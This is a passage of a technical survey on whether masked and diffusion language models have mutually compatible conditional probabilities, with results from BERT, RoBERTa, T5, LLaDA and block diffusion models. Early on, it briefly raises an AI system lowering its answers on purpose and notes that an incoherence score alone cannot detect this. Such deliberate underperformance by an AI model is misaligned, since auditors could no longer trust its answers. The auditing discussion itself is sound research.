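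### Excess loss limits incoherence

The excess log loss is the difference between the model's average loss and the average loss of the true conditionals. It sets an upper limit on the inconsistency score. The score is the smallest misfit between the model's conditionals and any joint distribution m. The true distribution p is one of the candidates for m, so the score can't be larger than the misfit of p:

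score ≤ sum over queries of β × E_p KL(p(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | X))

Here q is the model's answer, β is the query's weight, and E_p averages over contexts at their true frequencies. The right-hand side equals the β-weighted excess log loss.

In the running example, only P(X=1 | Y=1) is wrong. When the pavement is wet, answering 0.6 instead of 2/3 adds 0.0095 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the expected loss. The pavement is wet 60% of the time, so the overall excess loss is 0.6 × 0.0095, or about 0.0057. The score was much smaller, about 0.0010, because the minimisation can use a joint distribution that partly accommodates the wrong answer. The best one gives 0.612 for P(X=1 | Y=1), much closer to the model's 0.6 than to the true 2/3.

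Richardson offers another way to see this. If we add the data distribution to the predictor's conditionals and give it infinite confidence, the score of the combined collection equals the predictor's excess log loss on that data. Removing the data distribution cannot raise the score.

The bound holds only if both sides use the same queries and the same weights. A low average training loss therefore limits the score for the masks used in training, weighted by how often they occurred. It does not limit the score for a query that training never covered. If an auditor gives one query ten times its usual weight, that query's share of the bound grows tenfold.

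The inequality also gives an auditor a lower bound on the model's error. An auditor who has only the four altered answers can calculate the score and conclude that the model's excess loss is at least 0.0010 nats, whatever the true distribution is. The actual excess loss is more than five times that, but the auditor can't learn this from the answers alone.

A model can score zero and still have an arbitrarily large error. For example, the coherent model that gives 0.5 for all four conditionals has an excess loss of 0.193 nats, about 34 times that of the altered answers.

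The score also doesn't indicate where the error came from, because it depends only on the answers and their weights. It is 0.0010 whether the 0.6 came from a sample in which six of ten wet mornings followed rain, from training that stopped too soon, or from a system that lowered its answer on purpose. An auditor therefore needs other evidence to attribute the error to a goal.

### Does better training remove it?

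Training for accuracy does make the conditionals compatible in the limit, because the bound implies that the score is zero when the excess loss is zero. Reaching zero excess loss requires enough data, a network that can represent the true conditionals, an optimiser that finds them, and masks that cover every query of interest.

Li and colleagues prove more detailed results about how fast this kind of training approaches the true distribution. Hiding more variables at a time never makes the estimates less precise in the large-sample limit, and in their Ising experiments it lowered the error for the same amount of data. These results assume that every setting of the model's parameters defines a joint distribution, which rules out incoherence. The large-sample results also assume that one of those settings gives exactly the true distribution.

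A guarantee also exists for finite samples, but it is far too weak to reassure anyone about a language model. It bounds the distance between the learned joint distribution and the true one, and one term in the bound is small only if the number of training texts is large compared with V^(3L), where V is the vocabulary size and L is the text length in tokens. For ten-token texts and a vocabulary of 30,000, the guarantee is uninformative without more than 10^133 texts. Real networks learn from far fewer, and this worst-case bound may be very loose.

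A finite network trained on finite data will have some excess loss left, so the bound allows some incoherence. Incoherence also doesn't have to fall steadily during training. For example, the model that starts with 0.5 for every answer and later reaches the altered answers reduces its excess loss from 0.193 to 0.0057, but its incoherence score rises from 0 to 0.0010. The score would come back down only with further progress on the last answer.

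The four-cell test can also show large violations when the loss is almost perfect. Suppose a word has a true probability of 0.002 in some context and the model gives it 0.001. This adds only about 0.0004 nats to the loss in that context, but it halves the word's odds. If the model's other probabilities in the test are correct, the odds ratios in the two directions differ by a factor of two. Training on log loss does little to correct such errors, because the words rarely occur. Sana and colleagues draw the replacement words for their tests from a model's 50 most probable predictions, and when the model is confident, most of those 50 will be rare in that context.

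This may partly explain why larger models aren't reliably more consistent. Sana and colleagues found that the larger BERT was no less incompatible than the smaller one. Wagner and colleagues found that larger masked models were more consistent on real text, but saw no clear trend with size on their artificial sentences. Neither result contradicts the bound, since a larger model can have a lower loss and still be further from compatibility on the particular words tested.

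A more direct approach would be to penalise incompatibility during training, which Torroba Hennigen and Kim suggest for future work. But this penalty alone would not favour the true answers over other compatible ones, so a model could also reduce it by changing a correct answer.

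## How large is the incoherence measured in masked language models?

In an early paper on generating text with BERT, *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho (2019) claimed that BERT's predictions are the conditionals of a single joint distribution, which would make them compatible. They presented this distribution as a Markov random field, in which the probability of a text is proportional to a product of scores, one per position. BERT computes each score by hiding the token at that position and scoring it from the rest of the text. Dividing the product by its total over all possible texts of the same length gives a proper joint distribution.

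Cho later retracted the claim in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak* and credited colleagues at New York University with finding the error. Changing one token changes the input from which BERT scores all the other tokens, so their scores change too. The random field's conditionals depend on all of these scores, but BERT's prediction for a position depends only on the scores at that position. Cho concluded that BERT gives a conditional distribution for each token, but that there may be no joint distribution from which one can easily derive them.

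The rain example shows how much this matters, even when the conditionals are compatible and correct. With two variables, the random field multiplies P(X | Y) by P(Y | X) in each cell and then rescales the table:

| | Original table | Random field |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Rain, dry | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| No rain, wet | 0.200 | 0.114 |
| No rain, dry | 0.300 | 0.386 |

The random field counts the association between rain and wet pavement twice, once from each direction, so its odds ratio is 6 × 6 = 36. The probability of a wet pavement after rain rises from 0.8 to 0.91. (Wang and Cho used BERT's raw scores instead of its probabilities. That would change the marginals but not the odds ratio.)

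Later researchers dealt with the error in two ways. According to an update to Cho's post, Kartik Goyal, Chris Dyer and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick kept the random field in 2021 but changed the sampling method. They used BERT's prediction only to propose a new token, which a rule called Metropolis–Hastings accepts or rejects so that the samples follow the random field in the long run. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi et al., 2022) drops the random field and treats BERT as a dependency network, a set of separately estimated conditionals that may violate Bayes' rule. It uses pseudo-Gibbs sampling to construct a joint distribution from them. Both approaches sample from a definite distribution but leave BERT's own conditionals as incompatible as before.

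Such samples can still be readable. Wang and Cho asked annotators to rate the fluency of 100 sentences from each model on a four-point scale. The smaller BERT averaged 2.65, the larger one 2.37, and GPT, which is coherent by construction, 2.80. Fluent text is therefore poor evidence that a model's conditionals are compatible.

### Contradictory preferences between phrases

Young, Chen and You measured the contradictions directly in a short draft, *On the Inconsistencies of Conditionals Learned by Masked Language Models* (2022, revised twice by February 2024). Their first example comes from T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Unlike BERT, T5 can fill a gap with several words, so it gives a probability for a phrase as well as for a single word.

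Take two phrases that share a word, such as "brown cats" and "brown dogs". In any joint distribution,

P(brown cats) / P(brown dogs) = P(cats | brown) / P(dogs | brown)

because the probability of "brown" cancels. A coherent model that prefers "brown cats" when both words are missing must therefore also prefer "cats" once it sees "brown". Young and colleagues found that T5 models often reverse their preference between two similar phrases in this situation.

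BERT-style models predict only single tokens, so for them Young and colleagues used the four-cell test. They assembled 7,431 sets of four two-word phrases, such as the brown and white cats and dogs described earlier. The four-cell equation connects eight conditional probabilities, and any seven of them determine the eighth. The researchers solved for one probability and compared its logarithm with the logarithm of the model's actual answer. The average difference was 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. (RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT from Facebook.)

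If these are natural logarithms, 0.836 corresponds to a factor of about 2.3. For example, where the model gives a probability of 0.30, its other seven answers would typically imply either 0.13 or 0.69. The altered rain answers, with odds ratios of 6 and 4.5, differ by only 0.29 on the same scale. RoBERTa only fills in blanks and still shows this much incoherence, so an auditor should not consider a contradiction by a factor of two unusual in a masked model.

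Young and colleagues have doubts about their set of phrases, so the two averages are only rough estimates of the size of the incoherence. Results from the four-cell test depend heavily on the choice of words because the test is so sensitive to errors in small probabilities. The same average could also come from a model that is moderately wrong on every set or from one that is nearly right on most sets and very wrong on a few.

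### One question with two masks

Contradictory probabilities matter more to users when they change the model's answer. Young and colleagues tested for this by giving UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter Google model also trained to fill gaps, the same questions with different mask patterns. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average, two patterns led to different answers on 14% of the questions.

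The 14% doesn't measure how far apart the probabilities are. If the model gives two options 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change in the prediction is enough to reverse the answer. If it gives one option 0.9, the probabilities from two patterns can differ substantially and still lead to the same choice.

*Tractable Transformers for Flexible Conditional Generation* (2025) points out that training can't cover every possible query, so a model has to generalise to unfamiliar arrangements of mask tokens. If one of the two UL2 patterns was rare in training, part of the 14% may be due to poor performance on that pattern, though the two answers would still be incompatible.

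Wagner and colleagues found that T5's probabilities for two missing words can disagree between the two orders of filling them because of how the gaps are numbered. T5 marks gaps with numbered symbols, and in training the numbers always run from left to right. Swapping the symbols makes it fill the second gap first. When Wagner and colleagues tried this, the probability of the correct words fell for every pair, and it fell most for common phrases. They dropped the method because the unfamiliar format would have distorted the comparison of the two orders.

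Young and colleagues improved accuracy by combining the contradictory predictions from several mask patterns into a single answer, a method they call Ensemble of Conditionals. Combining them wouldn't help if every pattern led to the same mistakes, so the errors must be at least partly independent.

### Distance from the nearest joint distribution

Torroba Hennigen and Kim combined BERT's predictions in a more principled way, by finding the joint distribution whose conditionals are closest to those predictions. They took 1,000 examples from each of two datasets and hid two tokens in each example, either at random positions or next to each other. The method requires BERT to predict each hidden token given every token that could fill the other gap. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so each example requires about 60,000 predictions.

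The table gives the perplexity per token for BERT-base on the SNLI sentences, with the two positions chosen at random:

| | Both tokens hidden | One token hidden |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own predictions | 19.01 | 11.22 |
| Nearest joint distribution | 12.68 | 10.76 |

The large improvement in the first column means that the nearest joint distribution gives the actual pair of words a probability about 2.2 times as high, on a geometric average. Most of this improvement probably has little to do with incoherence, because BERT treats the two missing tokens as independent, while the nearest joint distribution can represent how they depend on each other. A model with perfect, compatible conditionals would show an improvement here too.

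The second column is a fairer test, because both rows are for the same query. Replacing BERT's predictions with compatible ones lowered the perplexity by 4%, or about 0.04 nats per token, but on news summaries the perplexity rose slightly. Where perplexity fell, the nearest joint distribution acts much like an ensemble, because it adjusts each prediction using the predictions made in the other direction. It also outperformed the distributions based on Markov random fields, which is not surprising if those exaggerate the dependence between words here too, as in the rain example.

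Even the nearest joint distribution doesn't reproduce BERT's conditionals, and any divergence that remains at the minimum proves that they are incompatible. Torroba Hennigen and Kim report an average remaining divergence of 0.007 over all words in the vocabulary, but 0.085 when the visible word is the one that occurs in the text. For comparison, the altered rain answers left a divergence of about 0.0005 per context.

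The search gives every context equal weight, and nearly all of the 30,000 possible words are very unlikely in any particular gap. BERT's predictions for contexts containing unlikely words are easy to match. If a word has a probability of 0.001 in the first gap, a joint distribution can divide that 0.001 among the words in the second gap in almost any way, so it can match BERT's prediction for the second gap when that word fills the first. This barely affects the fit to the other predictions. Even if the word's probability in one of them doubled to 0.002, the divergence there would rise by only about 0.0003.

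Likely words leave much less freedom because their cells in the table hold enough probability to matter in both directions. The words that occur in real text are usually likely, so the contradictions show up mainly among them. Averaging over the whole vocabulary would underestimate the incoherence in real text by a factor of about twelve.

### Filling two gaps in either order

Wagner and colleagues made the largest comparison across models. They computed the probability of two adjacent hidden words in both orders, as in the Llama 2 test described earlier, and defined the discrepancy as the difference between the two log probabilities. In the rain example, the two orders gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.36, a discrepancy of 0.105.

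The four-cell test uses only predictions with one token missing. This test also uses predictions with two tokens missing, for the first step in each order. A model could pass every four-cell test and still fail this one if its predictions with two tokens missing don't match its predictions with one missing.

The study included seven masked models with between 14 million and 550 million parameters: two sizes of RoBERTa, two of its multilingual version XLM-RoBERTa, and three of the masked network used to train ELECTRA. The other eleven models generate text from left to right and had to follow written instructions to fill the gap. These were five sizes of Flan-T5 and three sizes each of Llama 2 and its chat version.

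The real text came from Wikipedia and from about 2,000 news articles published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. RoBERTa and ELECTRA were tested on more than 200,000 word pairs from Wikipedia and more than 85,000 from the news.

Wagner and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test to check whether each model's discrepancies leaned towards one order. On Wikipedia, the discrepancies did so for all 18 models, and on the news articles they did so for all except Flan-T5-xl and the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

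The test doesn't measure how large the discrepancies are. Any repeatable discrepancy beyond rounding error is a contradiction, whether it is positive or negative. If half of a model's discrepancies were +3 and the other half −3, the model would be badly incoherent but pass the test, so the two exceptions may still be incoherent. With 200,000 word pairs, a model can also fail because of a very slight bias in one direction.

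In the masked models, the discrepancies had medians close to zero but varied widely. Neither order was much better overall, but the two often gave different probabilities for individual word pairs. In the left-to-right models, the medians were further from zero and the spread was often narrower, although the paper's discussion section attributes the larger variance to these models. The abstract describes the left-to-right models as less consistent, which is true of the medians.

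The comparison between the two kinds of model is weak because some of the left-to-right models' discrepancy could come from failing to follow the instructions. Wagner and colleagues therefore checked how highly each model ranked the correct word, and whether it gave a high probability to stopping after one word, as instructed. Flan-T5 and the ordinary Llama 2 models did reasonably well. Several Llama 2 chat models gave a high probability to stopping after one word but ranked the correct word poorly.

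### Where the contradictions are large

The results of the two orders differ most when one gap is much easier to fill than the other. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a news sentence contained the words "co-first authors James Pai", with "authors James" missing. When RoBERTa-base filled the left gap first, its suggestions included "year student" and "president Ken", which are wrong but mostly grammatical. When it filled the right gap first, they included "did it" and "ed it". A first name is hard to guess, and once the model had chosen a poor word for that gap, it had to choose the other word to fit.

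In a second example, the missing words were "friends said", in a sentence about people inside a safe zone. RoBERTa was about equally uncertain about both gaps, and nearly all of its suggestions made sense in either order.

The discrepancy was correlated with the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. The model tended to give the correct words a higher probability when it started with the gap that had the lower-entropy prediction while both words were missing. The correlations were stronger in the masked models than in the left-to-right ones. Part of the pattern of incoherence can therefore be predicted from the model's uncertainty alone.

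Incoherence also tends to be larger when two words are more strongly connected. Sana and colleagues found larger violations of the four-cell equation when the tokens had more influence on each other, and Torroba Hennigen and Kim found more remaining divergence for adjacent tokens than for tokens at random positions. This is mathematically plausible, because if two words have no effect on each other, the odds ratio is 1 in both directions and the directions agree. Suppose instead that a model overestimates the logarithm of the odds ratio by 10% in one direction and underestimates it by 10% in the other. The two estimates then differ by 0.02 if the true logarithm is 0.1, and by 0.6 if it is 3.

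The models' predictions are less coherent on text unlike anything they have seen, as the results on Wagner and colleagues' artificial sentences showed. The medians of the masked models were also further from zero on those sentences. Having seen a text before seems to make little difference, since the results for Wikipedia, which the models had seen in training, were similar to those for the new articles.

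This seems to conflict with Torroba Hennigen and Kim's finding that the divergence is smaller for unlikely words, but only because the two studies measure different things. The nearest joint distribution can match the predictions that follow an unlikely word with almost no loss of fit elsewhere, so such words add little to the divergence. The discrepancy between the two orders is a difference of logarithms, so it can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. For example, a pair with a probability of one in a million in one order and one in ten million in the other has a discrepancy of 2.3, although the probabilities differ by less than one in a million.

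An auditor therefore has to decide which of these matters. Log ratios are more sensitive to contradictions about rare events, including ones with serious consequences, but they also pick up many ordinary errors in the tails of the distribution.

### Does scale reduce it?

Most comparisons between model sizes show little or no improvement. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, nearly three times as many as RoBERTa-base, but its average gap in Young and colleagues' four-cell test was only about 5% smaller. The divergence that Torroba Hennigen and Kim measured changed little between BERT-base and BERT-large. Sana and colleagues found no improvement between the same two models.

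The abstract of Wagner and colleagues' paper reports that larger masked models are more consistent. Their plots support this for real text, where the spread of the discrepancies narrows as the models grow. But in their main regression, the coefficient for the size of masked models is positive, so the variance should increase with size. On the news articles, the coefficient implies that going from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large would add about 17 to the variance. That contradicts the plots so badly that the published table probably contains an error.

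A second regression fits each family of models separately. In all three masked families, the variance falls with size, as in the plots, but none of the trends is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only two or three models per family. According to the discussion, only Flan-T5 shows a significant trend, with less variance in larger models, but the regression table gives this trend the opposite sign. The study is good evidence that masked models of all the tested sizes are incoherent, but it doesn't settle whether larger ones are less so.

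These comparisons cover a narrow range of model sizes, since the largest masked model has 550 million parameters. Contradictions persist in the much larger gap-filling models T5-11B and UL2-20B, but those tests used different queries, so their results can't be combined with the others into a trend.

Nearly all of the masked models are also old. BERT dates from 2018, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa from 2019, and ELECTRA from 2020. The newest encoder with a published result is ModernBERT, from late 2024, which has the same basic design but uses newer training methods and far more data. On the four-cell test, Sana and colleagues (2026) report an incompatibility of 0.753 for ModernBERT-base, which has 150 million parameters. A coherent model would score zero. Across the masked models, the violations were spread over a wide range of sizes, so they don't come from a handful of strange sentences. The 0.753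 isn't directly comparable with RoBERTa's 0.836 because the two studies chose their test words differently, but several years of progress in training haven't made the conditionals compatible.

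## Are newer any-order and diffusion language models coherent?

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill a few gaps in an otherwise complete text. Masked diffusion language models use a similar kind of network to write entire texts, starting from only masks. They are also much larger. LLaDA, an open model from 2025, has 8 billion parameters, and its successor LLaDA2.0 has about 100 billion.

Training one network on many prediction orders predates diffusion. *DUEL* traces the idea to order-agnostic NADE, a 2014 model by Uria, Murray and Larochelle that extended an earlier fixed-order model. XLNet applied it to language in 2019. According to Xue and colleagues, XLNet drew a random order for each text but predicted only about a sixth of the positions. Hoogeboom and colleagues trained an any-order model with a diffusion-style loss in 2022. By 2025, two other groups had shown that masked diffusion models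 train on the any-order loss.

### Why the two losses are equal

Diffusion training draws a masking level t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token independently with probability t. It then sums the log losses on the hidden tokens and divides by t to compensate for heavily masked texts having more hidden tokens. Any-order training instead draws a random order, predicts the tokens one by one in that order, and sums the log losses.

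Both procedures average the same terms, the log losses for predicting one position from a set of visible positions, so they could differ only in how they weight each term. Suppose a text has L tokens and a query has n visible positions.

- A random order includes this query if the n visible positions come first, then the target, then the other L − n − 1 positions. This is true of n! × (L − n − 1)! of the L! possible orders.
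- At masking level t, exactly these n positions are visible with probability (1 − t)^n × t^(L−n). Dividing by t leaves (1 − t)^n × t^(L−n−1). The average over all values of t is a standard integral, equal to n! × (L − n − 1)! / L!.

The losses are equal because they give every query the same weight. In the rain example, each of the four queries (X alone, Y alone, Y given X, and X given Y) gets a weight of 1/2. For Y given X, the diffusion weight is t(1 − t)/t = 1 − t, which averages 1/2 over t, and the any-order weight is 1/2 because X comes first in one of the two orders.

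Diffusion training gives every context size the same total weight, so it covers queries that BERT's training almost never included. But when a context size has many possible queries, each one gets little weight. In a text of ten tokens, 1,260 different queries have five visible positions, and together they get the same weight as the ten queries with no visible positions. In a text of a thousand tokens, a particular query with half the positions visible will hardly ever come up twice.

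Xue and colleagues point out that, by the chain rule, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, whichever order the model uses. If a network's average loss is higher in one order than in another, it has not fully learned the conditionals for the worse order.

### Several joint distributions in one network

In the running example, an any-order network with the altered answers has one joint distribution when it predicts X first, with P(1,1) = 0.40, and another when it predicts Y first, with P(1,1) = 0.36. A generator that picks one of the two orders by a coin flip produces a third, their average, with P(1,1) = 0.38. All three are proper joint distributions, but none of them reproduces all of the network's answers:

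| | X first | Y first | Average | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Y = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y = 1 given X = 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Y = 1 given X = 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| X = 1 given Y = 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| X = 1 given Y = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A diffusion model's coherence depends on whether "the model" includes a rule for choosing which positions to fill. The network and a fixed rule together define a single joint distribution, as a left-to-right model does. The network's direct predictions for arbitrary queries may not fit any single joint distribution, and these are the predictions people get when they use it to fill a gap.

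Papers on any-order models usually define the model as the average over all orders. Peis, Olmos and Frellsen (2026), in *Order-Agnostic Autoregressive Modelling with Missing Data*, note that computing this average's exact conditionals requires summing over every order consistent with the observed values. That is impractical, so people use the network's direct answer instead. Peis and colleagues describe it as a highly accurate approximation. In the example, the direct answer for the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.60, and the exact one is 0.63.

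### The likelihood gap

The training loss is the average of the log losses of the separate orders. The log loss of the random-order generator is different, because one has to average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterwards. For rain and a wet pavement:

- log of the average: ln 0.38 = −0.9676
- average of the logs: (ln 0.40 + ln 0.36) / 2 = −0.9690

The difference, about 0.0014 nats, is the likelihood gap. It can't be negative, because the logarithm curves downwards (Jensen's inequality). The average of the logs is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the random-order generator, known in the diffusion literature as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

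The gap for an outcome is zero only if every order gives that outcome the same probability. In the example, the orders also disagree about a wet pavement without rain (0.20 and 0.24), where the gap is 0.0041. They agree about both outcomes with a dry pavement, so the gap there is zero even though the network is incoherent. A test for incoherence therefore has to cover many outcomes.

If the gap is zero for every outcome, all orders give the same joint distribution and the network is coherent. This is because every conditional the network can predict is a step in an order that starts with the visible positions and continues with the target, so it is a conditional of that shared distribution. Conversely, if the conditionals are compatible, their product is the same in every order, so the gap is zero. When outcomes are drawn from the averaged distribution, the expected gap equals the mean KL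 divergence of that distribution from each order's distribution.

When the orders give similar probabilities, the gap is about half the variance of the log probability across orders, so doubling the differences in log probability roughly quadruples the gap. In the two-word sentence from Wagner and colleagues, the two orders give probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, and the gap is 1.5 nats.

The likelihood gap is also part of the model's excess log loss. If the original table is the true distribution, predicting X first has no excess loss and predicting Y first has 0.0057 nats, so the average is 0.0028. The gap accounts for almost half of this. The rest is the error of the averaged distribution, which would remain even if the average were computed exactly.

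### Measuring the gap in real models

The average of the logs is easy to estimate without bias from a few random orders. The log of the average is much harder to estimate, because a text of 1,024 tokens has more than 10^2639 orders and the average depends mostly on the few that give the text an unusually high probability.

For example, suppose the log probability of a 1,000-token text follows a bell curve across orders, with a standard deviation of 10 nats, or 0.01 nats per token. The gap would be 50 nats. But most of the average probability would come from orders whose log probability is around 10 standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one order in 10^23 is that high. A sample of a few hundred orders would miss them, so the estimated gap would be far too small.

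An upper bound on the log-likelihood shows how much a sample may be missing. Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, get one from the fact that the logarithm always lies below its tangents. For any positive guess b at the true average a,

ln a ≤ ln b + (a − b) / b

with equality when b = a. In the example, a guess of 0.36 gives an upper bound of −0.9661, while the average of the logs gives a lower bound of −0.9690. The true value, −0.9676, lies between them. The unknown a appears outside the logarithm on the right-hand side, so replacing it with a sample average introduces no bias. For the guess, Ivanov and colleagues average the network's own probabilities over a separate sample of orders.

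They tested networks that write a text in blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. A block of four tokens has only 24 orders, so they could compute the average exactly. The table gives perplexity per token on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the likelihood gap that it implies in nats per token:

| Block size | Average of the logs | Log of the average | Gap |
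|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.36 | 18.46 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 22.18 | 18.67 to 19.24 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| 16 | 22.81 | 18.47 to 19.30 | 0.17 to 0.21 |

The networks are therefore incoherent within blocks as short as four tokens. In a four-token block, averaging over the orders gives the actual text a probability about 1.8 times as high as a typical order does. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the first column has some sampling error and *DUEL* lists a perplexity of 20.73 instead of 21.36 for what seems to be the same published network with blocks of four. With *DUEL*'s figure, the gap would be 0.12.

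A left-to-right model trained on the same data has a perplexity of 17.54. With blocks of four, about three quarters of the diffusion model's apparent disadvantage in log loss comes from disagreement between orders and disappears after averaging. Ivanov and colleagues emphasise that some disadvantage remained in every configuration they tested.

Other estimators can be misleading. An older method, TVO, should give a perplexity no higher than the true one, but for blocks of four it gave 18.55 when the exact value is 18.46. Ivanov and colleagues' bound is hard to make tight for models that don't work in blocks, because the probability of an entire text is the product of hundreds of small numbers and is difficult to estimate accurately. Nobody has yet measured the likelihood gap of a large diffusion model over a whole text.

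### One network with different unmasking rules

In practice, large diffusion models use a rule to choose which position to reveal, rather than choosing at random. LLaDA, for example, usually starts with the position where its prediction is most confident. Since this rule is deterministic, only one order could have produced any given text, so the sum over orders has only one nonzero term.

*DUEL* uses this to compute exact likelihoods. The method starts with a fully masked text and applies the rule to find the next position. It records the network's log probability for the true token there, reveals that token, and repeats until no masks remain. These log probabilities sum to the exact log-likelihood of the text under that rule. The computation takes as many passes through the network as generating the text would.

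The method also provides a test for incoherence. If a network's conditionals are compatible, every rule that reveals one token at a time gives the same likelihood for the same text. If two rules give different likelihoods, the conditionals are therefore incompatible.

The multiple-choice results, where LLaDA-8B chooses the answer with the highest likelihood, contain such differences. On one set of law school admission test reading comprehension questions, it got 60.2% right when it revealed the most confident position first and 65.1% when it worked from left to right. Both scores use exact likelihoods from the same network, so a coherent network would have scored the same both times. Over six tasks, the averages were 56.8% and 58.5%, respectively. Averaging log-likelihoods over random orders, the usual way to score LLaDA, gave 54.3%.

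LLaDA-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text also changed, from 15.29 when log probabilities were averaged over orders to 14.50 with the confidence rule. The improvement may come partly from a better order and partly from removing the likelihood gap, since a single order has no disagreement to average over. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

Ivanov and colleagues' results help with the block models, assuming the networks are the same:

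| Blocks of four tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Average of the logs over random orders | 20.73 |
| Most confident position first | 19.73 |
| Log of the average over all 24 orders | 18.46 |

The confidence rule does better than a typical random order but clearly worse than the average over all of them. Averaging probably cancels some of the errors, as with the Ensemble of Conditionals in the previous section.

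Exact likelihoods also lower an estimate of the computation needed to train diffusion models. An earlier study by Nie and colleagues concluded that these models need about 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. When *DUEL* scored the same networks from left to right, the factor fell to about 9.

These scaling results give some indication of whether larger models are more coherent. Using compute-optimal models with up to about a billion parameters, one can compare the loss over random orders with the loss from left to right:

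| Training computation | Random orders | Left to right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.449 | 3.398 | 0.051 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 3.110 | 3.044 | 0.066 |
| 10^20 | 2.897 | 2.825 | 0.072 |

A coherent network would have a difference of zero. Over this range, the difference grows with the amount of computation, even though both losses fall. It isn't the likelihood gap itself, and it may grow simply because the networks learn the left-to-right order faster than the others.

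### Predicting several tokens at once

In all of these comparisons, the model reveals one token at a time. Diffusion models are fast partly because they can reveal several tokens in one step, but doing so brings back the independence assumption, which causes an error separate from incoherence.

In the original rain table, where P(1,1) comes out as 0.30 instead of 0.40, the average loss in log-likelihood over all four outcomes is 0.086 nats, about 60 times the likelihood gap in the running example.

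Revealing several tokens at once also greatly increases perplexity in trained networks. For blocks of four tokens, Ivanov and colleagues report a perplexity of 97.78 when the network reveals the whole block in one step, compared with 18.46 when it reveals one token at a time. With two steps, the perplexity is between 21.55 and 27.40. For blocks of sixteen, a single step gives a perplexity of 398.63.

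With a single step, the likelihood gap is exactly zero because there is only one way to reveal everything at once, yet this procedure makes the worst predictions in the experiment. The network's conditionals are the same ones that give different likelihoods for different orders when it reveals one token at a time, so the gap tests the network only if the orders reveal single tokens.

The number of tokens revealed per step can also change which rule works best. Left-to-right unmasking did well in the multiple-choice tests, which used one token per step. But in a 110-million-parameter model that revealed two or more per step, it produced the most repetitive text of the three rules in *DUEL*, and the language model that judged the samples ranked it last. Neighbouring words depend strongly on each other, so predicting them independently probably works badly.

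### Separate networks for separate orders

In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied prediction order by training a separate network for each order. They used the chain rule to prove that a text's perplexity under a true joint distribution is the same in any order.

They trained 27 GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three model sizes, three orders (forward, backward and one fixed random permutation) and three random starting points. They gave every model the same texts, split into the same tokens. Each text began with a start symbol, so that the models also had to predict the first real token. Some earlier comparisons had left this symbol out, which can make the orders appear to differ when they don't. In the original rain table, for example, skipping the first prediction would leave a forward model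 with P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and a backward model with P(X=1 | Y=1) = 2/3, although both describe the same table.

On 9,413 held-out texts, the perplexities of forward and backward models had a correlation of 0.995, but the forward models did slightly better. The permuted models did much worse than either. The table gives the average difference from the forward models, divided by the standard deviation of the differences between texts:

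| Parameters | Backward | Permuted |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 2.15 |

These numbers measure how consistent the differences are across texts, not how large they are in perplexity. The advantage of forward over backward models became more consistent as the models grew.

Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to self-attention, the mechanism that determines how much a transformer uses each earlier token. In forward and backward models, attention was concentrated on tokens that were very close or very far away. In the permuted models, it was more spread out, especially in the early and middle layers, and mostly declined with distance. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The experiment never changed a model's attention while keeping the token order fixed, so the unusual attention patterns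 may result from the harder task.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that most of the information about a word is in the words near it, which a random order often hides. They compared a left-to-right model, models that each used a single random order, and a model trained on all orders, using sentences of up to 128 tokens. The model trained on all orders learned slightly more slowly at first but reached about the same final loss as the models with one random order. The left-to-right model did much better than both. The difficulty of any-order training therefore seems to come mainly from predicting words without their neighbours, and less from the number of orders.

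This experiment also shows that loss is a poor measure of coherence. A model that always uses the same random order is coherent by construction, yet its loss was about the same as that of a model trained on all orders, which generally isn't coherent.

Luo and colleagues suggest that deviations from the theory could help detect when a model's probabilities are inconsistent and therefore untrustworthy. However, each of their 27 models uses only one order, so each has a single joint distribution over texts. A difference between a forward and a backward model proves that at least one of them is inaccurate, but the probabilities within each model are still consistent. A contradiction appears only if someone combines answers from both, as with the forecaster's two separate sets of 100 mornings. Testing a single model for incoherence requires getting probabilities in both orders from the same network,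 as in the DUEL and TUBE experiments.

### Training fewer redundant conditionals

An any-order network could be less inconsistent if it had fewer ways to compute the same probability. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon proposed something like this in 2022. According to Xue and colleagues' summary, the 2022 method trains the model on a smaller set of one-variable conditionals and gives more weight to those it will probably need in use. The likelihoods improved, and the model could still answer arbitrary conditional queries.

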